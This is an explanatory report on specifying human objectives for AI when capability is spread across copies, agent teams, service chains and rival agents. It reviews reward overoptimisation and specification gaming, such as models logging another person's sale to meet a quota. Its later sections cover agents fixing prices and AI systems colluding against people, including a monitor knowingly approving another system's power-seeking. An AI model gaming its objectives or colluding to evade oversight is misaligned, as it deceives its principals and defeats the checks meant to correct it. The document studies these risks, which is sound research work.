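# Specifying Human Objectives When AI Capability Is Spread Across Many Systems

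## What it means to specify an objective, and how capability can be spread

Objective specification means stating, or training into an AI system, what the system should pursue and what it must respect while pursuing it. It matters most for goal-directed systems, which choose actions over many steps based on their expected effect on some outcome. Such a system acts on behalf of a principal, who may be a person or a group. When the system is trying to do what its principal wants, researchers call this intent alignment.

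Most of the literature considers one system with one principal. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) notes that research has tended to focus on the instructions, intentions or preferences of a single human operator. By 2026 this setup fits practice rather poorly, because companies run many agents at once and some have begun to deal with other companies' agents. Whether this makes objectives easier or harder to specify depends on what goes wrong with one system and one principal, so this section discusses that case first.

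### Proxies, and what optimisation does to them

People can rarely write down everything they care about, so designers give a system a proxy objective, a measurable stand-in for what they want, such as a game score for good play or a customer rating for good service. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, describes an agent that learned to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. It scored well while going round in circles indefinitely and never finished the race.

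*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines misspecification as any case where the proxy does not rank the possible outputs in the same order as the true objective. By this definition, almost every proxy is misspecified for some outputs. The damage depends largely on how hard the system optimises, because strong optimisation is more likely to produce outputs on which the two rankings disagree.

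Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect. Human judgements are expensive, so they let one large reward model (a model that scores answers for quality) stand for the truth, and they trained other reward models on its verdicts to serve as proxies. A language model then wrote *n* answers to a prompt, and the proxy picked the answer it scored highest. A larger *n* means stronger optimisation. They expressed that strength as a distance *d* between the model's ordinary output and the selected output: *d* is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far two probability distributions lie apart, and for this method the divergence equals ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. The true score then followed a simple curve:

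R(d) = d(α − βd)

Here α is the gain that each unit of distance brings at the start, and β is the rate at which the proxy's mistakes eat into the gain. The curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at d = α/β. Take α = 1 and β = 0.25, values chosen only to keep the arithmetic easy:

| Answers the proxy chooses from (approximate) | Distance d | True score R |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
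| 148 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 4 | 0 |

Picking the best of six answers helps the principal, and picking the best of 148 helps more. Beyond that point the winning answer keeps earning a higher proxy score while its true quality falls, until a choice among 24 million leaves the principal no better off, on average, than the first answer would have. (Gao and colleagues checked their formula up to 60,000 answers, so the bottom row is an extrapolation.)

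Gao and colleagues show that simple noise in the proxy is not enough to explain the fall in the true score. If the proxy equals the true score plus independent noise, and the true score and noise are both normally distributed, the true score still rises with the proxy, only more slowly. With equal variances, it rises half as much on average. An actual decline requires either noise that breaks these assumptions or a proxy that is systematically wrong in the unusual regions that strong optimisation reaches.

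The experiment used GPT-3-era models and a synthetic truth, which limits how far we can rely on its exact coefficients. The shape of the curve has held up better. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still treats the experiment as the closest empirical precedent, and reports the same rise and fall in methods that train directly on preferences with no separate reward model.

Agents show a related failure in office-like tasks. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tests models in eight settings where they could score well by doing something nobody intended. In one, it is the last day of the quarter, valid sales fall short of the quota, and the model can close the gap by logging a sale that belongs to someone else. Every frontier model tested exploited such loopholes at least some of the time in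 most of the settings. In four pairs of open-weight models, reinforcement learning for reasoning raised the rate by 32% to 170%. Explicit instructions against the exploit lowered the rate but did not bring it to zero. The models tested, including Claude Opus 4 and Grok 4, are older than those now in use, so the rates are weak evidence about current products. The effect of training is the more durable finding, and *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan, 2026) reports something similar in small text-based test worlds. Training directly on the visible reward widened the gap between that reward and a hidden measure of safety, because the model settled into a rewarding routine before discovering safer ones.

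### A correct signal and a wrong goal

Specifying an objective correctly does not ensure that a system will pursue it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know. It received a reward for each correct sphere and a penalty for each wrong one, so the reward signal was correct. During training, a partner bot visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to earn rewards by following it. When the researchers substituted a partner that always took a wrong order, the agent kept following and received repeated penalties, even though it could observe them.

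In goal misgeneralisation, a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal that only coincided with the intended one during training. Shah and colleagues distinguish this from ordinary breakdown, as when they turned an agent's view upside down and it got stuck near the top of the map. Getting stuck does much less harm than competently pursuing the wrong goal.

The remedies differ as well. For misspecification, designers need a better objective. For goal misgeneralisation a better objective is no help, since the reward was right all along, and the designers need training situations in which the intended goal and its look-alikes come apart. In another of the team's test worlds, agents trained on short episodes, nearly always with monsters about, went on collecting shields after the monsters had gone. Agents whose training included monster-free stretches did not.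 (A designer can also face both faults at once, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out.)

In the sphere experiment, the change between training and test was in another agent's behaviour. Such changes will be frequent in a world of many systems where agents routinely meet agents from elsewhere, and few designers will foresee them.

### Aligned with what?

Gabriel separates six meanings of "what people want", which this report has so far treated as one. An agent could follow *instructions*, but it might take them too literally, as when King Midas was ruined by getting his wish that everything he touched turn to gold. It could follow *intentions*, or what the principal meant by the instruction. This requires a good grasp of language and culture, and the intentions may still be misinformed or cruel. The third and fourth options are *preferences*, either as behaviour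 reveals them or as they would be if the person were rational and well informed. Behaviour is weak evidence of preferences because many different sets of preferences would explain the same choices, and because people who have been deprived often learn to want little. Rational, well-informed people may still have malicious preferences. The fifth option is a person's objective *interests*, but Gabriel objects that stealing may be in my interest without my being entitled to steal. The sixth is *values*, under which the agent does what it morally ought to do, as an individual or a society defines it. Someone then has to choose the values, and Gabriel regards finding a fair way to do so when people disagree as the central difficulty.

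He draws these distinctions mainly for one person with one agent. When there are several principals, the targets also differ in how much they take other people into account. An agent that faithfully follows its principal's instructions has no reason to avoid harming a third party unless the principal told it to, whereas an agent aligned with a society's values already has one. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) asks whether consumer assistants should consider only the user or also other people's goals and well-being. The answer matters more with millions of assistants than with one, because it then determines much of how they treat one another's principals.

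### Four arrangements

Capability can lie with many systems in several ways, and the arguments in this field often go astray by sliding from one to another.

The simplest way to spread capability is to run *many copies of one model*. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, does this when it scans open-source software for vulnerabilities. It assigns each copy its own codebase or file, and the copies don't need to communicate. A single objective works for all the copies, but they can also all make the same mistake. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which 18 of 30 agents that ran on the same model and started together gave their branch of a software project the same name. That coincidence was harmless, but when the shared choice is a bad one, the result is correlated failure, in which many systems go wrong together.

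An *agent team* consists of several agents with different roles that work for one principal towards one goal. One agent might plan a program while others write and test it. The principal has to specify the overall objective, and the team then has to specify sub-tasks that together still meet it.

*Specialised services in a chain* divide the work further. In an insurer's claims pipeline, one system might read the documents, another check the policy and a third propose a payment. Each has a narrow task, and none pursues the purpose of the whole pipeline. The services model of advanced AI and patchwork AGI both start from this arrangement. In patchwork AGI, general capability arises from many specialised agents, although no single agent has it.

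*Rival agents* serve different principals, or have conflicting goals. A buyer's agent that haggles with a seller's agent is the plain case.

These arrangements can overlap. A team may consist entirely of copies of one model, and two competing firms may rent their agents from the same supplier, in which case the agents pursue competing goals but make very similar errors.

In 2026 the common arrangements are those that stay inside one organisation. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes organisations that already use agents in production for documents, customer queries and code, and agents that are only beginning to interact across organisational boundaries. It sorts deployments by who governs them: one organisation that controls every agent, several organisations under agreed rules, or an open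 environment with no central authority. One organisation can control copies, teams and chains, so this evidence indicates that rival agents are the newest arrangement but does not rank the other three by how common they are. Anthropic similarly calls true multi-agent systems "still in their infancy". It observes that agents work together efficiently when they treat one another as tools with defined inputs and outputs, but struggle when they interact as long-lived peers with their own goals. Both accounts are qualitative judgements, and practice is changing quickly.

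### One power or several

An older distinction concerns power rather than the number of systems. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) introduced the word "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level that can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its domain. A world government could be a singleton, and so could a superintelligent machine. People now call a world unipolar if one system or coalition holds decisive power, and multipolar if several hold comparable power. Usage is a little loose. For example, *Multipolar Scenarios*, a wiki entry on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers, requires only that no single AI or agent take over the world.

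Bostrom gave the multipolar case its first long treatment in a chapter of his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He observed that forecasting such a world also requires knowing how the agents interact. He began with economics, arguing that if machines can replace people cheaply in a lightly regulated market, wages fall towards the price of the machine and income flows to the owners of capital.

A world with many AI systems is not necessarily multipolar. Bostrom noted that a singleton could contain an enormous variety of independent agents pursuing their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. A million copies of one model under one company's control might amount to a single power. The 2005 essay also contains an early form of the hope that plurality limits damage. If one state among many adopts a ruinous economic system, others overtake it, its people leave, and neighboring states provide better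 examples, but nothing outside a singleton can correct it if it goes bad. Bostrom weighed this against things a singleton could do that a divided world perhaps could not, such as ending arms races.

### Three questions

Three questions run through everything that follows.

1. Does each system still need a correct objective?
2. If every system correctly serves its own principal, is the outcome one that people want?
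3. Does an error in one system's objective do less harm because the others exist?

They can succeed or fail separately. For example, four furniture makers might each use an AI agent to buy hinges from the same supplier.

Each agent needs a sound objective, whatever the other three do. An agent that pursues the lowest unit price will buy hinges that snap. Anthropic's example of an incomplete request is "buy me new shoes", which doesn't specify size, budget or timing. An order for hinges is just as incomplete, and good instructions to a competitor's agent don't supply the missing details.

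Now suppose all four objectives are sound. Each firm needs 100 boxes and the supplier has 400. A rumour of shortage goes round, and each agent, expecting the others to pad their orders, asks for 130. The supplier raises the price and shares out the stock in proportion, so every firm receives the 100 boxes it needed all along and pays more for them. No agent erred. Had one of them ordered only 100 while the rest ordered 130, its firm would have received about 82. This is a coordination failure, an outcome worse for everyone than another they could have reached by acting together. (The supplier, of course, is delighted.)

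Selling agents can produce the opposite pattern, benefiting their principals at outsiders' expense. Anthropic placed three to eight agents in a pricing game and told each to maximise its own profit. Agents with a private channel agreed on minimum prices by the third round, and agents without any direct channel matched prices to the penny through the public listings.

Großmann (2026) states in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* that alignment does not generally compose, meaning that systems that are each aligned can form a group that is not. Cases like the hinges show that composition can fail, but not how often or how badly.

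Suppose one of the four agents ignores quality. Its firm's cupboards fall apart, customers go to the other three makers, and the harm stays small, much as Bostrom described for states. But if all four firms rent the same model, all four agents may make the same error, leaving customers with no sound competitor to turn to. One agent's mistake can also lead the others to act badly. If one agent orders 300 boxes by mistake, the other three see the stock vanish and start ordering more than they need.

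## The argument that specialised services avoid the problem

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed that all advanced AI could work like the insurer's claims pipeline, as a set of services with narrow tasks. If he is right, the answer to the first of the three questions is reassuring, because no system needs an objective broad enough to go badly wrong.

Drexler wrote the report at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, partly in reply to Bostrom's picture in *Superintelligence* of a single agent that improves itself and pursues goals across the whole world. He calls his alternative comprehensive AI services. In this model, general intelligence belongs to the whole collection of services, which can develop new ones on request.

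### From development to advice

AI research and development consists of many loosely connected tasks, such as inventing training methods, building benchmarks and designing chips, and no single task requires every skill. Drexler reasons that if AI can gradually automate human tasks in general, it can automate these too. AI would then speed up AI research, perhaps very sharply, without any machine that rewrites itself. The improvement happens in the research process, so the products can stay fixed. A translation program, for example, doesn't need to be able to build better translation programs. Developers can test a fixed product before release, pool the experience of all the copies in use, and replace it with a better version later.

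Drexler then looks at the tasks themselves. Google's translation system has no goal beyond translating the sentence in front of it, and a more intelligent system would translate better without acquiring a wider goal. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. His instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals would seek some of the same means, such as staying in existence and acquiring resources. Drexler points out that if intelligence can serve any goal, it can serve one that ends in two seconds and has a fixed budget, and an agent with such a goal would waste effort by acquiring resources. He adds that strong optimisation can make a system safer, since developers who penalise cost and delay also penalise off-task behaviour.

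Gao and colleagues' curve casts doubt on that last claim, because strong optimisation made results worse even on a fully bounded task. Bounds on time and resources limit how far the damage spreads, but they do not correct the proxy.

Agents enter the model only as one kind of product. People value AI for what it does, whether that is driving a car or proving a theorem, and no particular service needs every skill. Since the collection can develop a new service whenever someone wants one, Drexler sees nothing useful left for a general, self-improving agent to add. (He has no quarrel with agents that have limited tasks, such as the software that steers a car.)

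Finally, people keep the large decisions and use AI for advice. Suppose an advisory system proposes a plan that is worth V to the client if followed and nothing otherwise, and the client follows it with probability p. A system optimised for results will maximise p × V, and it can raise p by flattering, frightening or misleading the client. Drexler would instead optimise for the plan's value given that the client accepts it, which is V alone. To use invented numbers, suppose half of clients would accept a dull plan worth 10 and nine in ten would accept a glamorous one worth 8. The first system would push the glamorous plan, because 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 is more than 0.5 × 10 = 5. The second would propose the dull plan and gain nothing by making it look better than it is.

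The adviser can also offer several plans with their benefits, drawbacks and risks, so that nobody has to reduce the client's preferences to a formula. There is no time for this in missile defence or high-speed trading. There usually is in strategy, because leaders can approve a plan in advance that includes very fast responses, and Drexler expects them to keep their authority. He is less confident about the market for advice, because if advisers compete for customers, people may choose the most appealing advice, as they already do with news.

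### What remains to be specified

Medical research is the clearest example. Drexler quotes a worry from Soares, an alignment researcher, about a superintelligent system told to cure cancer. Nothing in that goal rules out stealing resources or kidnapping people for experiments, so the designers would have to build a great deal of human morality into the objective. In Drexler's model, nobody has to define human welfare for a machine, because no system has the goal of curing cancer. Separate services model cells, run experiments and compare research proposals, while physicians, patients, regulators and legislatures oversee the parts that affect people.

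Specialised services still require a good deal of specification, since each task needs a purpose, a scope of action, a budget and a list of permissible side effects. Drexler hopes that models trained to predict human approval and disapproval will supply much of the necessary common sense, but he notes that they can miss consequences nobody predicted. He also accepts that the classic alignment problems return for tasks of broad scope, and that a system that gives people what they think they want can still harm them.

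| What someone must settle | With one general agent | With many services |
|---|---|---|
| What people want overall | The designers, in the agent's objective | People, informally, each time they choose |
| The purpose and limits of each task | The agent | People, with help from development services |
| Trade-offs between aims | The designers, in the agent's objective | People, by choosing among plans |
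| How the tasks fit together | The agent | People, or a coordinating service |

The last row is easy to overlook. Suppose that in the insurer's pipeline one service reads the date on each claim form and another rejects any claim dated after the policy ended. A customer has an accident in March, cancels the policy in April and sends in the form in May. Both services do what their specifications require, and the insurer wrongly refuses to pay. Someone needed to specify that the check should use the date of the accident, and that requirement belongs to the pipeline more than to either service.

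### Whether agents would win anyway

If general agents do more for their users than services do, people will build agents whatever the advantages of services. Alexander (2019), reviewing Drexler's report in *Book Review* on the blog Slate Star Codex, found much of the picture sensible but could not settle whether agents do more. Some tasks, such as planning a defence against nuclear attack, have few past examples to learn from, and people handle them with common sense drawn from thousands of other subjects. According to Alexander, Drexler answers that broad knowledge and reasoning can still be provided as a service.

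Alexander also wondered whether agents might be easier to train. If systems gain broad reasoning by competing in simulated worlds, they might also develop something like the drives of evolved animals. Thinking well may also require agency, since a good thinker constantly decides what to read, whom to ask and which part of a problem to tackle first. He expected pressure to build agents eventually, and admitted he did not understand why Drexler disagreed.

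Large language models have since provided evidence for both sides. They acquired broad knowledge mainly by learning to predict text, with no simulated struggle for survival, and users can hold them to a narrow job with a prompt or a little extra training, all of which fits the services model well. But one language model can now translate, summarise, write code and hold a conversation, and developers can turn it into an agent with further training and some tools. This counts against Drexler's argument that services would grow out of ordinary development while general agents would need conceptual breakthroughs. Developers have built such agents because customers want whole jobs finished without supervising every step, which also counts against his claim that general agents offer no compelling value.

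Human review also takes time. In cancer research, most people would probably accept a delay while experts check each sub-task, but in trading a delay of seconds can ruin a strategy. A lot of ordinary business, such as purchasing and customer service, falls between these extremes, and a firm loses a little each time it waits for a person. The case for keeping people in charge of strategy does not help much there, because each decision is small.

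### When the parts make up an agent

Even if services prevail, a collection of them might behave like one goal-directed system. Drexler replies that this does not follow from the intelligence or rationality of the parts. There is no standard way to combine the preferences of several agents into one, and game theory shows that rational agents can reach outcomes that leave all of them worse off than necessary. A client can also ask one service for a proposal and its competitor for a criticism, which makes no sense with a single agent. (He thinks that collusion among sufficiently varied systems would be easy to disrupt.)

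This shows that a collection of services need not be an agent. Whether a particular collection is one depends on how people connect the services. Drexler concedes that combinations of services could do everything a general agent does, that connected services might develop agent-like behaviour nobody intended, and that no clear boundary separates agents from other systems.

One of his own examples shows how easily the distinction between bounded services and unbounded systems can disappear. He imagines a system trained by reinforcement learning, with free access to the internet and the objective of maximising the flow of money into certain accounts. It might bet on a fall in share prices and then crash a power grid. Suppose a program that only commissions bounded services had the same objective. One service might write a news story, another place a trade, and another test a network for weaknesses.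 Each would finish in minutes and stay within its budget, but the program ordering them would have no stopping point. Großmann's point about alignment therefore also applies to boundedness, since a system can lack the property even when all its parts have it.

Memory makes the problem harder to spot. A service that resets after each job cannot build on earlier jobs, but one that keeps notes on its customers, as a good assistant does, could learn to act now to bring about a result next month.

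### If somebody builds one regardless

Drexler thinks general agents will probably appear unless someone actively prevents them, and that good services will make them easier to build. But if strong services come first, he argues, a dangerous agent will arrive in a world where people already have superintelligent advice and well-resourced defences, so it will have no overwhelming advantage.

For this to work, the defenders must have the better services. A country that made a secret advance in computing hardware could gain a decisive lead with services alone. The expected order of events has also become doubtful, because developers now sell the same models as services and as agents. Strong services may still help to contain a badly specified agent, but they would have to do so while general agents are spreading, and probably with much less time to prepare. The argument then relies on other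 systems to limit the harm when someone gets an objective wrong, so it no longer avoids the problem of specifying objectives.

### Patchwork AGI

Drexler thinks it is safer to spread general capability over many services. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) start from a similar picture but worry that general capability could arrive this way without anyone intending it, or even noticing at first. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can perform any task humans routinely perform. In the patchwork hypothesis, a network of agents meets this definition before any single agent does.

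The economic argument is that frontier models are too expensive for most jobs. A business that wants invoices read will choose a cheaper model that reads them well enough, and a specialised model may still be slightly cheaper even if frontier models fall sharply in price. Demand therefore produces many specialised agents and software that sends each task to a suitable one. The saving from using a specialist has to exceed the cost of finding it, briefing it and checking its work, so shared communication standards matter a great deal. Tomašev and colleagues expect the network of agents to stay sparse if connecting them remains costly, and to grow very fast if that cost falls close to zero.

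They illustrate the division of labour with a financial report. Agent A receives the request and asks Agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings, Agent D runs code to analyse the trends, and Agent A combines the results into a summary. The group can produce a financial analysis although none of its members can do so alone. This is a long way from doing everything humans do, so the example is best read as showing how agents can combine their abilities. It also shows that Agent A has to understand the report's objective, including whether it is for an investor, a regulator or a journalist, while Agent D can do its job perfectly without knowing this.

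An agent like A, which divides up work and assigns it, is called an orchestrator. General capability could appear quite suddenly if a new orchestrator made good use of a loose network of specialists, which may have been available for years. But Tomašev and colleagues also think a patchwork could form without a central orchestrator, as agents borrow or buy skills from one another. Human specialists might do some of the work too. Tomašev and colleagues would still count the result as patchwork AGI in a weaker sense, provided the agents set the objectives and people only carried out narrow tasks.

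Specifying objectives is particularly difficult without an orchestrator. With one, a principal at least knows where to send instructions. Without one, each principal instructs only their own agent, and nobody has stated what the network as a whole should pursue. Tomašev and colleagues therefore liken the problem more to governing a system than to aligning a single mind, and propose market rules for it. They still require every agent to be aligned, so on their view distributing capability adds the task of governing the network to that of aligning each agent.

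Recognising a patchwork AGI would be difficult because there is no single system to test. The paper's main criterion is that a network routinely solves tasks none of its members can solve alone, across enough kinds of thinking to count as general. Observers could track the hardest tasks that groups of agents complete, and how often new combinations of agents produce new abilities. They could also map which agents communicate, and look for stable, heavily connected clusters that might be becoming the core of a general system. Agents are harder to map when they copy themselves, create sub-agents, or disappear and start again under another identity. If the change is gradual, there would be no clear threshold to wait for, so observers would have to watch the growth of collective ability.

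### Single models and groups of agents in 2026

The hypothesis rests partly on the weaknesses of individual models. Tomašev and colleagues wrote that no single model came close to the full range of human abilities, and that most models could not manage software tasks longer than about three hours. That figure was soon out of date. METR, which measures AI capabilities, estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long they take a skilled human. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and cautioned that its current tasks cannot measure reliably beyond that point.

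This weakens the part of the hypothesis that depends on complementary skills. If one model can find the filings, extract the figures, run the code and write the summary, the four agents in the financial example become one agent with several tools. The price argument is less affected, since a model that can do nearly everything may still be too expensive to use for reading invoices. Other agents would also still be useful for checking the work of a model that succeeds half the time on long tasks. But the main test for recognising a patchwork becomes less useful, because there are fewer tasks that only the group can do as individual members grow more general. A network could be extremely powerful through speed and numbers without passing the test.

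Developers have strong reasons to run agents together. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) reports that Claude Research, an Anthropic product in which a lead agent directs several others, outperformed a single Claude Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal test of research tasks. Calling tools in parallel cut the time for complex queries by up to 90%. The system also used 3.75 times as many tokens, the units of text that a model processes, and Epoch AI attributes many of the gains from such systems to this extra computation. The gains are largest when a task splits into parts that need little shared information. Several agents editing the same program can easily interfere with one another's changes.

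These agents are all instances of Claude, and their roles differ because Anthropic's engineers gave them different prompts. The example supports the idea that a group can do more than one agent, but gives little support to the idea that groups succeed by combining specialists with different abilities. A group of copies has advantages, such as easier coordination, but also carries the risk of correlated failure. Reid and colleagues reported that agents from different organisations have only begun to interact, so the open market of specialists that Tomašev and colleagues describe mostly does not exist yet.

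More general models weaken the hypothesis by making it less likely that AGI will first appear as a patchwork of limited parts, but larger groups support it by making it more likely that the most capable system in use will be a group, whatever its members can do alone. METR's measurements and Anthropic's test cover different tasks, and neither shows how work is divided between single models and groups. The distinction is also becoming less clear, because a single model may start several copies of itself during a long job.

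Who divides up the work may matter more than the number of agents. Under the services model, people define each task with help from AI. In Claude Research, Anthropic's engineers wrote the roles by hand and set how many agents to start for each kind of query. Epoch AI expects such arrangements to become less common as developers train models to choose the number of agents, split the task and resolve conflicts between agents. People would then specify the overall objective, and the lead agent would write the specifications for the other agents.

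## The argument that many systems would hold one another in check

When one furniture maker's agent bought hinges that snapped, customers could go to the other three makers. Many people hope that if several far more powerful systems existed, an error in one system's objective would likewise do limited harm, because the others would obstruct that system.

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein make the case with a thought experiment. Suppose each new superintelligent system has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. If one system defeats all the others, people have a 10% chance of a good outcome, whereas if a large population of systems survives, about a tenth of them will share humanity's values. The two philosophers think people are better off with many systems, partly because a weak party can still matter as a member of a coalition, as small states do in international relations.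 They hold this view tentatively, since people could also become casualties of a long war among the systems.

The thought experiment includes no mechanism by which a tenth of the systems would protect anyone from the rest. A more exact version of the argument does include one, and it doesn't require any of the systems to be aligned.

### Competition among misaligned providers

In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) imagine a doctor who consults several AI models about treatments. Each model's objective includes patients' wellbeing but also favours its sponsor's drugs, so the doctor can't fully trust any of them. Each drug has only one manufacturer, so if every manufacturer has a model on the market, averaging across the models cancels the biases and leaves the patient's interest.

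Their formal model is a game between one user and several providers. The user has to choose an action without knowing the state of the world (which disease the patient has, for example), and the providers have information that would help her. The game runs as follows:

1. Each provider commits to a conversation rule, which fixes how its model will respond at any point in a conversation. Releasing a model with fixed weights is a commitment of this kind.
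2. The user studies all the rules and works out the best way to question the models.
3. She talks to each model privately, updates her beliefs, and takes the action she now expects to be best.
4. She and all the providers receive payoffs that depend on her action and on the state of the world.

The providers try to influence what she does, and they care about her choice whether or not she follows their advice. Collina and colleagues study the game's Nash equilibria, which are sets of rules in which no provider could do better by changing its rule while the others keep theirs.

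The key condition concerns the providers' values taken together. Write u(a, y) for the value to the user of action a in state y, and Uᵢ(a, y) for its value to provider i. There must be weights wᵢ, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c, such that for every action and every state

|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

In words, some weighted average of the providers' values, shifted by a constant, is always within ε of the user's values. These weights must exist, but nobody has to know them.

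Take three options and two providers:

| Option | Value to the user | Value to provider A | Value to provider B | Average of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 18 | 10 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 0 | 8 | −8 | 0 |

Provider A ranks the options in exactly the wrong order, and provider B exaggerates the differences between them. Their average still matches the user's values exactly, so ε is zero. (Collina and colleagues put all values on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding 8 to every number in the table and dividing by 26 would do this without disturbing the averages.)

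If a second provider with A's values replaces provider B, every weighted average of the two providers' values is (2, 6, 8). This still ranks the options in the reverse of the user's order, and adding a constant can't change the ranking. The smallest possible ε is 8, which is large given that the user's values for the best and worst options differ by only 10.

This example shows what the condition requires. It doesn't prove that competition will lead the user to option 1. For that we need the theorem, which holds that in every Nash equilibrium the user's expected payoff is at least

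U* − 2ε

where U* is what she would get from a single provider that shared her values perfectly. The theorem also assumes that if one provider became perfectly helpful, the user would end up making the same choices whichever provider it was. This holds whenever a perfectly aligned provider could teach her which action is best.

For the proof, take any equilibrium and suppose one provider switched to the rule a perfectly aligned provider would use. The user could ignore all the others, so she would get at least U*. No provider gains by switching from an equilibrium, so each does at least as well in the equilibrium as it would after the switch. The same is then true of any weighted average of their payoffs. One such average stays within ε of the user's own payoff, apart from the constant, which cancels. She is therefore at most 2ε worse off in the equilibrium than after the switch, with one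 ε coming from each side of the comparison.

In the example, if the user is about to choose option 3, provider A is content, but provider B would gain 26 points by telling her about option 1. The situation is therefore not an equilibrium.

Collina and colleagues prove two variations. In one, the user reports her beliefs truthfully and chooses with some randomness, favouring the actions that look better. She still does nearly as well even if an aligned provider could teach her only roughly what each action is worth, although the guarantee is somewhat weaker. In the other, she tests every model before signing a contract with the best one. The bound of U* − 2ε then holds without any assumption about how much an aligned provider could teach her.

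They also tested how easily a set of models might meet the condition by having GPT-4.1-mini judge 1,000 ethical scenarios. Its answers to a plain prompt represented the user's values, and its answers to 100 rewordings of that prompt represented 100 imperfectly aligned providers. In a parallel test on films, the average ratings of real viewers represented the user's values. With all 100 providers, the best weighted average had about half the squared error of the best single provider on the ethical scenarios, and less than a third on the films. A simple average did poorly, and on the films it was worse than the best single provider, so just polling the models would not have produced the benefit.

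The ethics result should be read with some caution because the same model played both the user and the providers. If GPT-4.1-mini has a moral blind spot, all of its versions probably share it, and the test could not reveal it. The film test is more convincing because it compares the models with actual people.

Collina and colleagues then computed equilibria for small versions of the game with up to six providers, in which the user contracts with one of them. The user never did worse than the theorem guarantees. In most cases, adding a second provider helped her considerably. But the calculations assume perfectly strategic players, so they don't show how real companies or language models would behave.

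The theorem assumes that the user draws correct conclusions from everything she hears, and that the providers reach an equilibrium that is hard to compute even in simpler games. It also treats all users as having the same values, and its fixed rules are a poor fit for models that remember past conversations and adapt to them. The largest restriction is that the providers only talk, while the user takes every action herself. The theorem therefore applies better to Drexler's advisers than to agents that trade, write code or operate machinery on their own.

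Within those limits, it implies that no individual system needs a correct objective, provided that the systems' errors differ in the right way.

### Shared errors

A provider whose errors match those of existing providers adds nothing, like the second copy of provider A. Collina and colleagues suggest one reason to hope that providers' errors will differ. If developers all aim at the user's values and miss in random directions, their errors should mostly cancel.

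Suppose each provider misjudges an option by about 3 points in a random direction. The average of 25 independent providers will be off by only about 0.6 points, which is 3 divided by the square root of 25. But if every provider also overrates the option by 2 points, the average will remain about 2 points too high however many providers join. (Overrating every option by the same amount would be harmless, since the constant c would absorb it.)

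Correlated failure also weakens Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's thought experiment. If 20 systems each have an independent 10% chance of being aligned, the chance that at least one is aligned is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. If those 20 are copies of four models, and copies always share their values, the chance falls to 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. If all 20 are copies of a single model, it is 10%, the same as in a world with one winner.

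Real systems may not be fully independent of one another. Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written essays on solving the alignment problem, expects copies of one model to be very alike in whether they are aligned. He also expects some correlation between successive generations of a model, and between models that different companies train in similar ways. If a rogue system at one company needs help from a system at another, people are safer when the two companies trained their systems quite differently.

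Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that every frontier model they tested sometimes exploited loopholes, so models from several developers share at least one bad tendency. This is only indirect evidence of correlated failure, because the harm depends on how often models fail together, and two models can both be prone to cheating without cheating on the same task in the same way.

Variety can also make alignment harder. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein point out that a method that aligns one system may not work on a very different one. If developers all copy the best available method, they may therefore make each system safer but the whole group more likely to fail together. Collina and colleagues ask how anyone could audit whether the models on the market meet their condition, which would be useful to know before relying on competition.

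### Collusion and bargaining

Systems with different goals can still benefit from cooperating against people. Carlsmith describes a system that is supposed to monitor another for attempts to gain power but knowingly approves one. The two systems might cooperate because they share long-term goals or because they have a deal that serves both. Copies of one model are more likely to share goals, although each copy might want power for itself. They may not need to communicate if each can predict what the other will do.

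The competition theorem doesn't protect against deals like this, because in a Nash equilibrium no provider can gain by changing its rule alone, and the game leaves out payments between providers. Suppose two options are worth 10 and 0 to the user. Provider C values them at 12 and −6, and provider D values them at 2 and 24. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the providers' values average to the user's, so the condition holds exactly.

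On its own, C would tell the user about the first option. But D gains 22 points if the user takes the second, so D can give C 20 points to keep quiet. C then ends up with 14 points instead of 12, D with 4 instead of 2, and the user with nothing.

But C would do even better by taking the payment and then telling the user anyway. Much of the disagreement about collusion is over whether AI systems could make such deals binding.

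Drexler thinks people could usually disrupt conspiracies among AI systems if the systems were varied enough. Variety would help because a conspiracy has to include every system that might expose it. Rewarding some systems for finding faults in the others' work gives them an incentive to expose the rest. People can also limit what the systems remember and which others they can contact, which leaves them little chance to build trust.

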